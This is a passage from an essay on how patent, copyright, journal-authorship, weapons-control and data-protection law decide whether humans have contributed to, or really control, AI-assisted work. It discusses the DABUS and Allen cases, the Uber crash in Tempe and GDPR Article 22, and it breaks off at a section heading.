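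Filewrapper's *USPTO's 2025 Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* points out that examiners could hardly know how much AI had contributed unless the applicant told them, and that the old test gave applicants a reason to play down AI's role. Applicants do have a duty to disclose information that would make an invention unpatentable. In 2024 the USPTO said this could include evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution, but it expected applicants would rarely need to submit anything.

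The bar at the patent office is now lower in practice, however the test is worded, but it may be higher in court. A competitor accused of infringing a patent has good reason to investigate who conceived the invention, and can ask for the records. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) cites *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, in which the Federal Circuit reaffirmed in April 2026 that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct the error. The owner cannot do that if no human conceived the invention, because there is no correct inventor to name.

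The same case shows why patent owners might prefer AI to remain a tool. According to Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor*, if an AI system could be a joint inventor, a patent that didn't name it would omit a true inventor and could be invalid.

Rich and Borella advise inventors to sketch or write down their idea before they open an AI tool, and to keep their prompts, the replies and a record of any changes they make. This advice applies the old demand for corroboration to AI use. A prompt log could be better evidence than a polished draft, since it shows the order in which ideas appeared and whether each came from the inventor or the AI.

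### Other countries

Patent offices elsewhere mostly agree that an inventor must be human, but they differ in how much they require of that human. The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a person but does not check whether that person is actually the inventor. In February 2026, one of its appeal boards ruled on another of Thaler's applications, for a food container (*T 0528/25*). This time Thaler had named himself as the inventor, but he said in an addendum that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

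The board found that these statements contradicted each other and that the form therefore did not clearly identify an inventor. It also said that developing an invention with AI always takes some human input, so in principle a person who made a causal contribution can be found and named. Thaler submitted a final version with only his name on it, which said less about how the invention came about. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* reports that this version would on its face have solved the problem, but it came too late and the board dismissed the appeal.

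Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been more accommodating in June 2024. According to the German summary in WIPO's *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, the court held that a person can be named if their contribution "substantially influenced the overall success", and that the kind and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. The court let Thaler name himself as the inventor who had induced DABUS to generate the invention, and treated the remark about DABUS as legally irrelevant. Boehmert & Boehmert (2024) explain that, in the court's view, a human takes part in every invention, whether by programming the system, training it, starting the search or selecting from the results.

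Several people in the American examples did those things and did not qualify. Maverick oversaw the system's training, and Ruth and Morgan started the search and approved the result. *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions* (Kim, 2025) criticises the German decision as a "surface-level approach". That seems fair, because a test that some human will always pass cannot distinguish a designer from a bystander. In the court's defence, it was deciding what an applicant may write on a form, and it left the applicant responsible for telling the truth.

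In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court looked more closely at the facts. According to the European Patent Office board, it accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had at least helped to supply data and train DABUS, had accepted its finished solutions and had recognised that they were a protectable invention. Under the 2024 American principles, general training and recognition would not have been enough.

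*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that the Japan Patent Office considers what a person contributed to the invention as presented in the description and drawings, not solely in the claims. Someone whose idea appears only in the description could therefore count as an inventor in Japan but not in the United States. In China, guidelines from December 2024 distinguish AI-assisted inventions, to which a human made a substantial contribution, from AI-generated inventions, to which no human did. Noonan reports that China also requires inventors to be human because only "civil subjects" can hold an inventor's rights. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only that the paperwork is in order.

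### Creating test cases on purpose

No court appears to have decided how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor when AI is used. The German and Swiss courts accepted Thaler as the inventor, and the American courts dealt only with applications that named no human. Noonan, writing after the European decision of February 2026, says that no US appellate court has yet invalidated a patent on the ground that generative AI conceived the invention.

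Shchetynin and colleagues propose creating test cases. Companies, universities or public bodies would produce a series of inventions with different amounts of human and AI involvement, and apply for patents on them in several countries. Each application would describe exactly who did what. If a patent office rejected one for lack of a human inventor, the applicants would appeal, so that higher courts would have to explain what human contribution is required.

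In the stricter version of the plan, the researchers would score each invention from 0 to 1 for the human share of the work and arrange the inventions in order of score. If patent offices behave consistently, they will reject every invention below a certain score and accept every one above it. That score would be the minimum human contribution. A broader version would instead vary the technology and the way people used AI, which would cover more kinds of cases but identify the minimum less precisely. The team favours combining the two.

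In an August 2024 survey, 23 intellectual-property professionals, professors and AI experts judged whether a researcher who used AI met the legal criteria for an inventor. In one case, the researcher asked ChatGPT to write patent claims for a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible. Seventeen percent of respondents agreed that the researcher met the criteria, and 69 percent disagreed. In a second case, the researcher went on to ask for a single frame with a folding fork and folding chainstays, the tubes that hold the rear wheel. Agreement rose to 30 percent, and disagreement fell to 35 percent.

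Many more respondents, 65 percent, agreed in the case of a researcher who used AI to simulate an existing air-disinfection device and find better settings for it, even though the software found the settings. The survey is too small to be strong evidence of professional opinion, and its respondents had no power to grant a patent. Still, it is interesting that they favored the person who set up a simulation over the person who told ChatGPT how the bicycle should fold, because the latter had supplied an actual feature of the design.

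That result is a problem for the single score. The survey's bicycle designer and simulation user made different kinds of contribution, with no obvious way to tell whose was larger. American courts also don't measure inventorship as a share of the work. One suggestion may have been enough to make Link an inventor, but difficult laboratory work was not enough for Broder and Mitsuya. The broader version of the plan would probably teach more, because it would produce reasoned decisions about different kinds of contribution without requiring anyone to score them.

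The plan also relies on patent offices to take up the question. If an applicant in Europe wrote that the machine had conceived the invention, the patent office could refuse the application for contradicting the form, as it did Thaler's, without ruling on the human's share. In the United States, Henry Perritt has already done something close to the experiment. In November 2024 he asked ChatGPT to design a system that would search for products infringing a patent. He applied for a patent on the result, declared how he had used AI, and said he believed the application went beyond what Ruth and Morgan did when they redesigned their transaxle.

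The office issued a final rejection in March 2025, finding that the invention was obvious and not the kind of thing a patent can cover. It did not object to Perritt as the inventor. Shchetynin and colleagues suggest that his contribution may have been sufficient, or that the change of policy under President Trump may already have had an effect. The examiner may also have seen no need to consider inventorship when there were already two good reasons to reject the application.

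## Do the authorship rules of copyright and science set a better test?

Copyright law and scientific journals also decide who made a work, but they use different criteria from patent law. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, such as the words of a story or the lines of a drawing, but not the idea itself, so a person can think up a picture and still not be its author. Journals put more weight on who will answer for any errors in a paper.

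### Why a prompt is not enough for copyright

The main American statement is *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights. After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether copyright can cover AI output, the Office concluded that existing law was good enough. Copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, but using AI only as an aid does not reduce an author's protection. For cases in between, the Office asks how much control a human had over the expression.

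The Copyright Office decided that a prompt alone gives too little control for authorship. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* explains that the Office compared prompting to commissioning an artist. The client may give detailed directions, but the artist decides how to carry them out, so the client has contributed only ideas.

One of the Copyright Office's examples was a prompt for a cat in a robe and glasses, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with further instructions about lighting and composition. Foley's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* recounts that the prompt left the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose to the software. The prompt also didn't specify the human hand that holds the newspaper in the finished picture.

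The Office thinks that writing more prompts doesn't strengthen a user's claim to authorship. It compared this to "re-rolling" dice, since the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Office's further point that the user's lack of control is even clearer when a system rewrites the prompt internally. The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors of an output by choosing and endorsing it.

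Artists have long used chance, and some commenters thought this undermined the Office's reasoning. They pointed to Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung his paint, and to wildlife photographers who set up cameras to capture an animal when it steps into the frame. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office replied that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". Pollock could not know exactly where each drop would land, but he chose the colours and the layers and moved his own arm. The reply works less well for the photographer, who chose the spot and the angle but may be asleep when the animal arrives.

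The Office accepts other kinds of human contribution. If an artist feeds a drawing into an AI system and the drawing is still visible in the output, the artist owns the copyright in that part. Someone who arranges AI-generated pictures into a comic book can own the arrangement without owning any of the pictures. Someone who edits an output can own any changes that are creative enough.

An early work to benefit was *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that the AI company Invoke registered in early 2025. Its maker generated a picture, then selected regions for the software to replace, about 35 times in all. The Copyright Office refused registration at first but reversed its decision after Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces, so Invoke can't stop others from copying an individual piece.

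Control over expression is a strict form of direction because the person's choices have to show in the finished work. Being able to reject an output and ask for another is not enough. The person does not have to understand the work, however. An engineer who rearranges an AI-drafted report on groundwater may own the copyright in the arrangement even if they haven't noticed that the figures are wrong.

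The test also gives strange results when the value of a work lies in its idea. If Lichtman and Tao write up the Erdős proof in their own words, they own the copyright in those words, even though the AI system found the argument. An inventor who thinks up an entire machine and asks a chatbot to describe it may own no copyright in the description. Those results are right for copyright, which leaves ideas to other areas of law, but the test would be a poor general standard for who did the work.

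Another difficulty is that the answer depends on the software. The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology", so its answer could change if systems start to follow instructions more closely. The same detailed prompt could then fail the test with a system that follows instructions unreliably and pass with one that follows them closely, though the person did the same thing both times. Mondaq also complains, reasonably, that the Office did not fully explain why a highly detailed prompt, combined with extensive refinement, would still give too little influence. If a prompt dictates a paragraph word for word and the system reproduces it, the person's own writing is visible in the output and should count. The Office did not say at what point between that prompt and the one for the cat an instruction becomes expression.

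### Thaler's picture and Allen's 624 prompts

Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system DABUS as an inventor, also tried to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed another of his systems, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author and said it had made the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued. A district court and then the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. both ruled that a work needs a human author. Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* records that Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2025 and that the government opposed his request in January 2026. The Court declined on 2 March 2026.

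Like *Thaler v. Vidal*, the case did not settle how much a human must contribute. Thaler had disclaimed any part in making the picture, and when he later argued in court that he himself was its author, the judges considered the argument too late.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, does raise that question. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, edited the result, and won first place with it at the Colorado State Fair. He applied for copyright in September 2022 and told the Copyright Office that he had entered "numerous revisions and text prompts at least 624 times". Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use* notes that he would not disclose the prompts because he considered them confidential. The Office's Review Board found that AI had made more than a trivial part of the image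 and told him to exclude that part from his claim. He would not, so the board refused the registration.

In court, Allen first argues that the Copyright Act doesn't limit which tools an author may use. He also says he would pass the Copyright Office's own test. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he points out in his brief that the Office had acknowledged his input on the image's genre, tone, colours and style.

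Allen's most interesting argument is about photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer could own the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had produced the image. Allen says that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result, and that the Copyright Office demands a precision from AI users that it has never demanded from anyone else.

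The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* was filed on 16 January 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, it argues that Allen communicated ideas to a system that then made its own expressive choices, and that he could have registered his Photoshop edits if he had agreed to leave out the rest.

Allen is right that the standard for photographs is very low. Almost any holiday snapshot qualifies, however little thought the photographer gave it. But *Sarony* is not much help to him. The photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light, and the court relied on those choices. The camera then recorded what was in front of it. Midjourney had no scene to record, so somebody or something had to determine what each figure in Allen's picture would look like.

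The count of 624 prompts is weak evidence of whether Allen made those decisions. If each prompt corrected a particular fault in the last picture, he may have controlled a good deal of the result, but repeating much the same request 624 times would only have given him many pictures to choose from. The prompts could help settle this, but Allen chose not to show them to the Office. By mid-2026 both sides had finished their written arguments and the court had not yet ruled. Frankfurt Kurnit expected the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human creative direction is enough.

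### Chinese and Italian courts ask for records

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a user named Li was the author of a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had posted the picture, which showed a young woman, online, and a blogger named Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the technical parameters and kept adjusting them after seeing the first results, and the court regarded those choices as an expression of Li's own taste. It ordered Liu to apologize and pay Li 500 yuan (about $70).

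The US Copyright Office would call much of that re-rolling the dice. The two authorities looked at similar conduct and disagreed about whether repeated adjustment gives a person control or just more options. It can do either, depending on whether the adjustments have the effect the user intended.

Later Chinese claimants had less success. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect images of butterfly-shaped chairs that a designer had made with Midjourney. The designer could not reproduce the images or supply records that showed personal creative choices. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to a picture of a cat-themed crystal pendant, because the claimant had kept no record of making it and instead offered a simulation done afterwards. Both decisions are consistent with the one from 2023, since they leave open the possibility that prompting can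 make someone an author, but they require the person to prove what they did.

A court in Genoa took a similar approach on 6 November 2026, in a dispute over "Italian Brainrot", a cast of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names. A French rights-management company and two creators, one from Indonesia and one from Brazil, asked for an urgent order to stop a line of trading cards, figures, sticker albums and magazines. The judge refused because the claimants had not shown that they were likely to hold a copyright, according to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), which relies largely on the trade site PPC Land's reading of the order.

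The claimants' main evidence was a reconstruction of the ChatGPT session that produced the lead character. The session lasted about 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the user discarded. The judge wrote that it was "only 15 minutes" and did not indicate the kind of authorial work that the law requires. An unsigned list of characters did not help the claimants either. The court ordered them to pay about €8,059 of the other side's legal fees.

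Italy had amended its copyright law in 2025 to deal with AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the law now protects works people create with AI tools, but only if they are "the result of the author's intellectual work". The law sets no minimum time, and the judge's remark about 15 minutes would be a bad rule if other courts adopted it, because a photographer can take a protected picture in a fraction of a second and someone can spend a week prompting without deciding anything. The lack of reliable evidence is a better reason for the judge's decision.

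The Genoa order is an interim decision, and the claimants have reserved an unfair competition claim for a full trial. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports a related dispute in California between a French startup representing several young creators and the company behind a hit game that uses the characters.

In *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, written for the Italian magazine Panorama, Giulio Coraggio (2026) concluded from the Genoa case that creators in the age of AI must also be able to prove their authorship. Patent lawyers give inventors the same advice. It favours people who keep good records, who are not always the people who contributed most. Meme creators in particular rarely expect to need dated drafts.

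### What medical journals require of an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes the authorship rules that most leading medical journals follow. An author has to meet all four of its criteria:

1. make a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
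3. give final approval of the version to be published;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising the money or supervising the research group is not enough by itself to make someone an author. The committee also expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part of the work, and to have confidence in their colleagues' work.

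The first criterion is much wider than conception in patent law, because it covers collecting data as well as having the idea. With AZT, Broder and Mitsuya did not qualify as inventors, but the 1985 paper that reported their tests lists Mitsuya as first author and Broder as last, the two most prestigious positions in a medical paper. The paper also lists four of the company's five named inventors, but not the fifth, Janet Rideout, who had picked AZT for screening.

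The other three criteria have no equivalent in patent law or copyright. Nobody can review a paper critically without understanding at least some of it. Final approval gives each author the power to stop publication, which is a form of direction. Accountability continues after publication, when a reader may report an error in a table. In principle, this test is much better than conception or control over expression for judging whether people direct and understand their work.

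It still has gaps. An author can promise to have questions investigated without being able to answer them personally. If a medical journal's rules had applied to the deletion-channel paper, Papailiopoulos would have had a good case under the first criterion, and he could have approved the paper and promised to look into any errors, all without fully understanding the proof. Only the requirement of critical review might have been hard for him to meet, and the committee does not say how deep that review must go.

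The committee added rules on AI in May 2023. Journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors are responsible for anything they submit that AI helped to produce. They should review and edit it carefully, since AI can produce statements that sound authoritative but are wrong, incomplete or biased. They should tell the journal how they used AI, in both the cover letter and the paper.

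These rules exclude AI systems from authorship but don't specify how much a human must do. A researcher who asks an AI system to analyse a dataset and write up the results must disclose this and take responsibility for the work. The rules leave it to the researcher, and perhaps any co-authors, to judge whether the researcher has also made a substantial contribution.

### Do authors follow the rules?

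Authors were breaking the committee's rules well before chatbots. In *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2011), Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors about articles that six leading medical journals had published in 2008. Of the 630 who replied, 21 percent described an article with at least one honorary author (named without having done enough to qualify) or ghost author (not named despite having done enough). Honorary authors were more common, appearing on about 18 percent of articles. The true figure may well be higher, since respondents were reporting on their own papers.

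Disclosure of AI use appears to be far worse. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimates that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that a full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 in various fields found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI. About 70 percent of the journals studied had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure, but AI-assisted writing had grown just as much in those journals as in the rest.

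The gap is too large to be explained by the two studies covering different sets of papers, or by some authors who may have used AI only to correct their English, which not every journal asks them to report. Researchers who disclose that they used AI risk looking lazy, and they are unlikely to be caught if they don't. An editor who receives a paper with no disclosure therefore learns almost nothing about how the authors wrote it, and has only their signatures as evidence that they reviewed it.

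## What does "meaningful human control" require?

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person might be present when a machine killed someone but have no real say in it. The standard requires people to have enough control over a system to answer for what it does, whereas authorship and inventorship rules decide who gets credit for a work. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied the standard to cars, hospitals and recruitment software.

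### From a campaign paper to the UN

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and the group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the argument to two premises: that letting a machine use lethal force with no human control is wrong, and that some kinds of human control are not good enough. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes illustrated the second premise in 2016 with a person who takes part in every attack but decides nothing, pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

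Many governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons were happy to discuss control. Abbink and colleagues point out that the phrase "meaningful human control" left room for some autonomy, and that diplomats could understand it without technical training and use it without having to define "autonomy".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, refers to judgment instead of control. It says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. On this view, a ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles may already have exercised enough judgment, even though the machine chooses what to shoot. "Control" suggests that the captain can still affect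 what happens next. In office work, a manager who thought carefully about whether to delegate a report to AI, and then never looked at the result, could claim to have exercised judgment but hardly control.

The gap may be smaller in practice. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in a disjointed form and should openly adopt it as its targeting standard.

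### What states agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that combined the rival terms into "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

The draft became weaker over time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited using weapons that operate without such control. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text still called for control but no longer made clear that a weapon without it was banned.

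By the experts' last session, the draft did at least explain what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, and the scale and number of attacks;
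- assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

Most of this is direction, since it concerns what people can decide, change or stop. The draft covered understanding separately, by requiring that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The drafters had deleted similar language by January 2026, restored it by August, and removed it again in the final hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the experts' chair in the transcript of preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

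The final wording was "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said that each state should decide what form control takes.

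In November 2026, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide their next step. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the target date as 2028. States can therefore start drafting, but they have not settled whether the result will be binding or what it will contain, including how much human control it will require.

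### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have been more specific than diplomats. The best-known account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. A thief who would have walked away on seeing a police officer has that kind of control, while someone acting on a compulsion that no reason could interrupt does not. The paper extends this idea from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and proposes two conditions for meaningful human control.

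**Tracking** means the system responds to the relevant human reasons. If the facts changed and gave people good reason to want something different, the system's behaviour would change too. **Tracing** means at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

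Neither condition requires anyone to press a button or watch a screen. More automation can improve tracking. Abbink and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't be drunk, so it may respond better than some drivers to the reasons for not hitting people.

It can also respond much worse. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking,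 to avoid false alarms.

The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a person in the road. It did respond to some human reasons, since Uber's engineers had wanted to prevent needless braking.

Tracing is harder to judge. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, looking at a phone. The driver could have braked, and knew that watching the road was the job. But to understand the car's capabilities, the driver would have had to know about the software's blind spot for pedestrians. Uber's engineers were in a better position to know that, but they were not in the car, and the company relied on the driver to catch the software's mistakes. It seems too generous to say that the engineers satisfied the condition just because they could have understood both the system and their responsibility for it. If "in a position to understand" covers people who never looked into the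 danger, almost any company with competent engineers would pass.

The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety board had also blamed the driver's inattention, but it criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as well. Such uneven blame may be common. Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

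### Turning the conditions into design properties

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to make a system "responsive to human reasons". Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed four properties that designers could aim for, and illustrated them with automated vehicles and AI-based hiring:

1. The designers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within those limits.
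2. The people and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the task, of each other and of their surroundings.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property would have required Uber to keep its car off roads where people cross between crosswalks until its software could recognise them. The second would have required the driver to know that the software could not yet do so. The third is the most useful for judging responsibility, because it compares a person's responsibility with their ability and authority, which organisations often fail to match. Uber's driver was able to brake but had no authority over the software or the test programme, so the managers who had that authority should have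 carried a good share of the responsibility.

If a bank makes a clerk responsible for every loan an AI system approves, but gives the clerk two minutes per file and no power to reject a loan, the clerk has far more responsibility than control. The bank can fix this by giving the clerk more time and the power to reject loans, or by moving the responsibility to whoever set the two-minute limit.

### Is the standard too vague to use?

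Critics have called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague for as long as it has existed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), states were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant in September 2025, more than a decade after the talks began. The vague wording may also have made agreement possible, since Russia and Türkiye could both accept a requirement of control while insisting that it changed very little.

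The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is easier to defend for cars or loans than for weapons. Law depends on vague standards, which courts make more precise by deciding cases. Drivers must take "reasonable care", for example, and although nobody can say exactly how much that is, thousands of cases have made it clearer. Few disputes about a missile's software will ever reach a judge, so courts will have little chance to clarify the standard for weapons.

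A better reply is to spell out what control requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said that the measures listed in the experts' draft gave "practical operational guidance" on control. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch or whether its software limits it to a certain area without first defining "meaningful". Human Rights Watch also considered the requirement's content more important than the term states choose for it.

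A more serious problem is that "meaningful human control" has no measurable threshold. DiNapoli makes the same criticism of the rival phrase "human in the loop", which sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. Even who is in the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only monitors it from outside if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. "Meaningful" at least implies a minimum, but doesn't define it.

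Researchers have tried to fill this gap for particular technologies. For example, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) proposed a quantitative framework for automated driving. But even with a good scale, someone would have to decide what score is enough, and that threshold should be higher for a missile than for a spelling checker.

Another option is to set tests that an arrangement must pass. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) proposes tests of controllability, authority and contestability, and argues that organisations need evidence for claims of meaningful oversight. A reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on an independent judgment in the time available. These tests don't produce a number, but some arrangements clearly fail them, including the one in which the clerk has two minutes and no power to refuse. Legislators have taken a similar approach in data-protection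 law and the EU's AI Act.

The remaining objection is that programmers, managers, buyers, regulators and users each influence what a modern system does, and perhaps none of them controls it. The philosophers' account addresses this by allowing the person who understands the system to be different from the people whose reasons it tracks. But the tracing condition requires only "at least one" person, which may be too few. One person could have the knowledge and another the power, as in Tempe, or the only engineer who understood the system could leave the company soon after launch.

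For AI-assisted work, it seems sensible to require that someone with the power to change the result also understands enough to know when to use that power. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. This is a realistic demand because users need to know what the system does and when it is likely to fail, but don't need to understand the mathematics.

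Organisations also can't establish meaningful human control just by appointing someone to be in control. Abbink and colleagues explain that lawyers normally define control independently of its consequences, so a court should not find that a person had control just because it would be convenient to hold someone accountable. By that reasoning, an organisation that has a signature on an AI-drafted report still has to show that the signer had control.

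### Control and conception

Tracing resembles the knowledge that patent law requires for conception, because both depend on what a real person had in mind. Having a job title or owning the machine is not enough for either. An engineer who approves an AI-designed bracket without reading the drawing meets neither requirement.

Inventorship and meaningful human control require different knowledge. An inventor can be unsure whether the invention will work, but a person in control of a system must know what it is likely to do, including the harm it could cause. When Burroughs Wellcome's scientists conceived of AZT as a treatment, they did not understand its effects well enough to give it to patients unsupervised.

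Unlike conception, control can lapse. If an update changes the software and nobody studies the new version, the people in charge may no longer understand what they are running.

The largest difference is that someone can control a thing without having created it. Airline pilots control aircraft they did not design, and a hospital can control an AI diagnostic tool that it bought. If the engineer studies the AI's drawing of the bracket, works out how the bracket could crack and sends back any unsafe version, the engineer controls the work, even if the software drew every line.

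The US patent office made the same distinction in its 2024 guidance, since withdrawn, which said that maintaining "intellectual domination" over an AI system does not by itself make a person an inventor. The phrase comes from older decisions such as *Morse v. Porter* (1965), in which the patent office's board said that inventors may adopt other people's suggestions, even one that proves to be the key to the problem, if they keep intellectual domination of the work and select or reject ideas as they go. Such an inventor dominates the making of the invention, whereas someone who dominates only the AI system can set its budget, veto its output and switch it off without contributing an idea.

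Patent law also judges each person separately, whereas meaningful human control describes a whole arrangement. An AI system might produce a safe bracket because its developers trained it well and understood its limits. The arrangement could then satisfy both tracking and tracing, even if the engineer who requested the bracket understood nothing about it. An assessor using the standard to judge that engineer's contribution would have to ask whether the engineer personally understood the design and could have changed it.

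## How does the law tell real oversight from a rubber stamp?

European data-protection law restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone, which gives companies a reason to involve a person. If any human involvement were enough, a company could comply by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out when a person's part in a decision is real. Their rules cover decisions about identifiable people, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits, so they would not apply to an AI-designed bracket. But they address the same worry, that someone has approved the software's work without adding anything to it.

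### Why a token human is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.

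A human can enter the process before or after the decision. If a person is meaningfully involved beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can ask for a human to step in afterwards, and can state their case and contest the outcome.

EU regulators say in their guidelines that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", so a single click by an employee doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

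Authority is a form of direction, and competence is close to understanding. None of the criteria concerns who proposed the decision first, so a loan officer can meet all of them while agreeing with the software's proposal.

### A credit score and a deactivated driver

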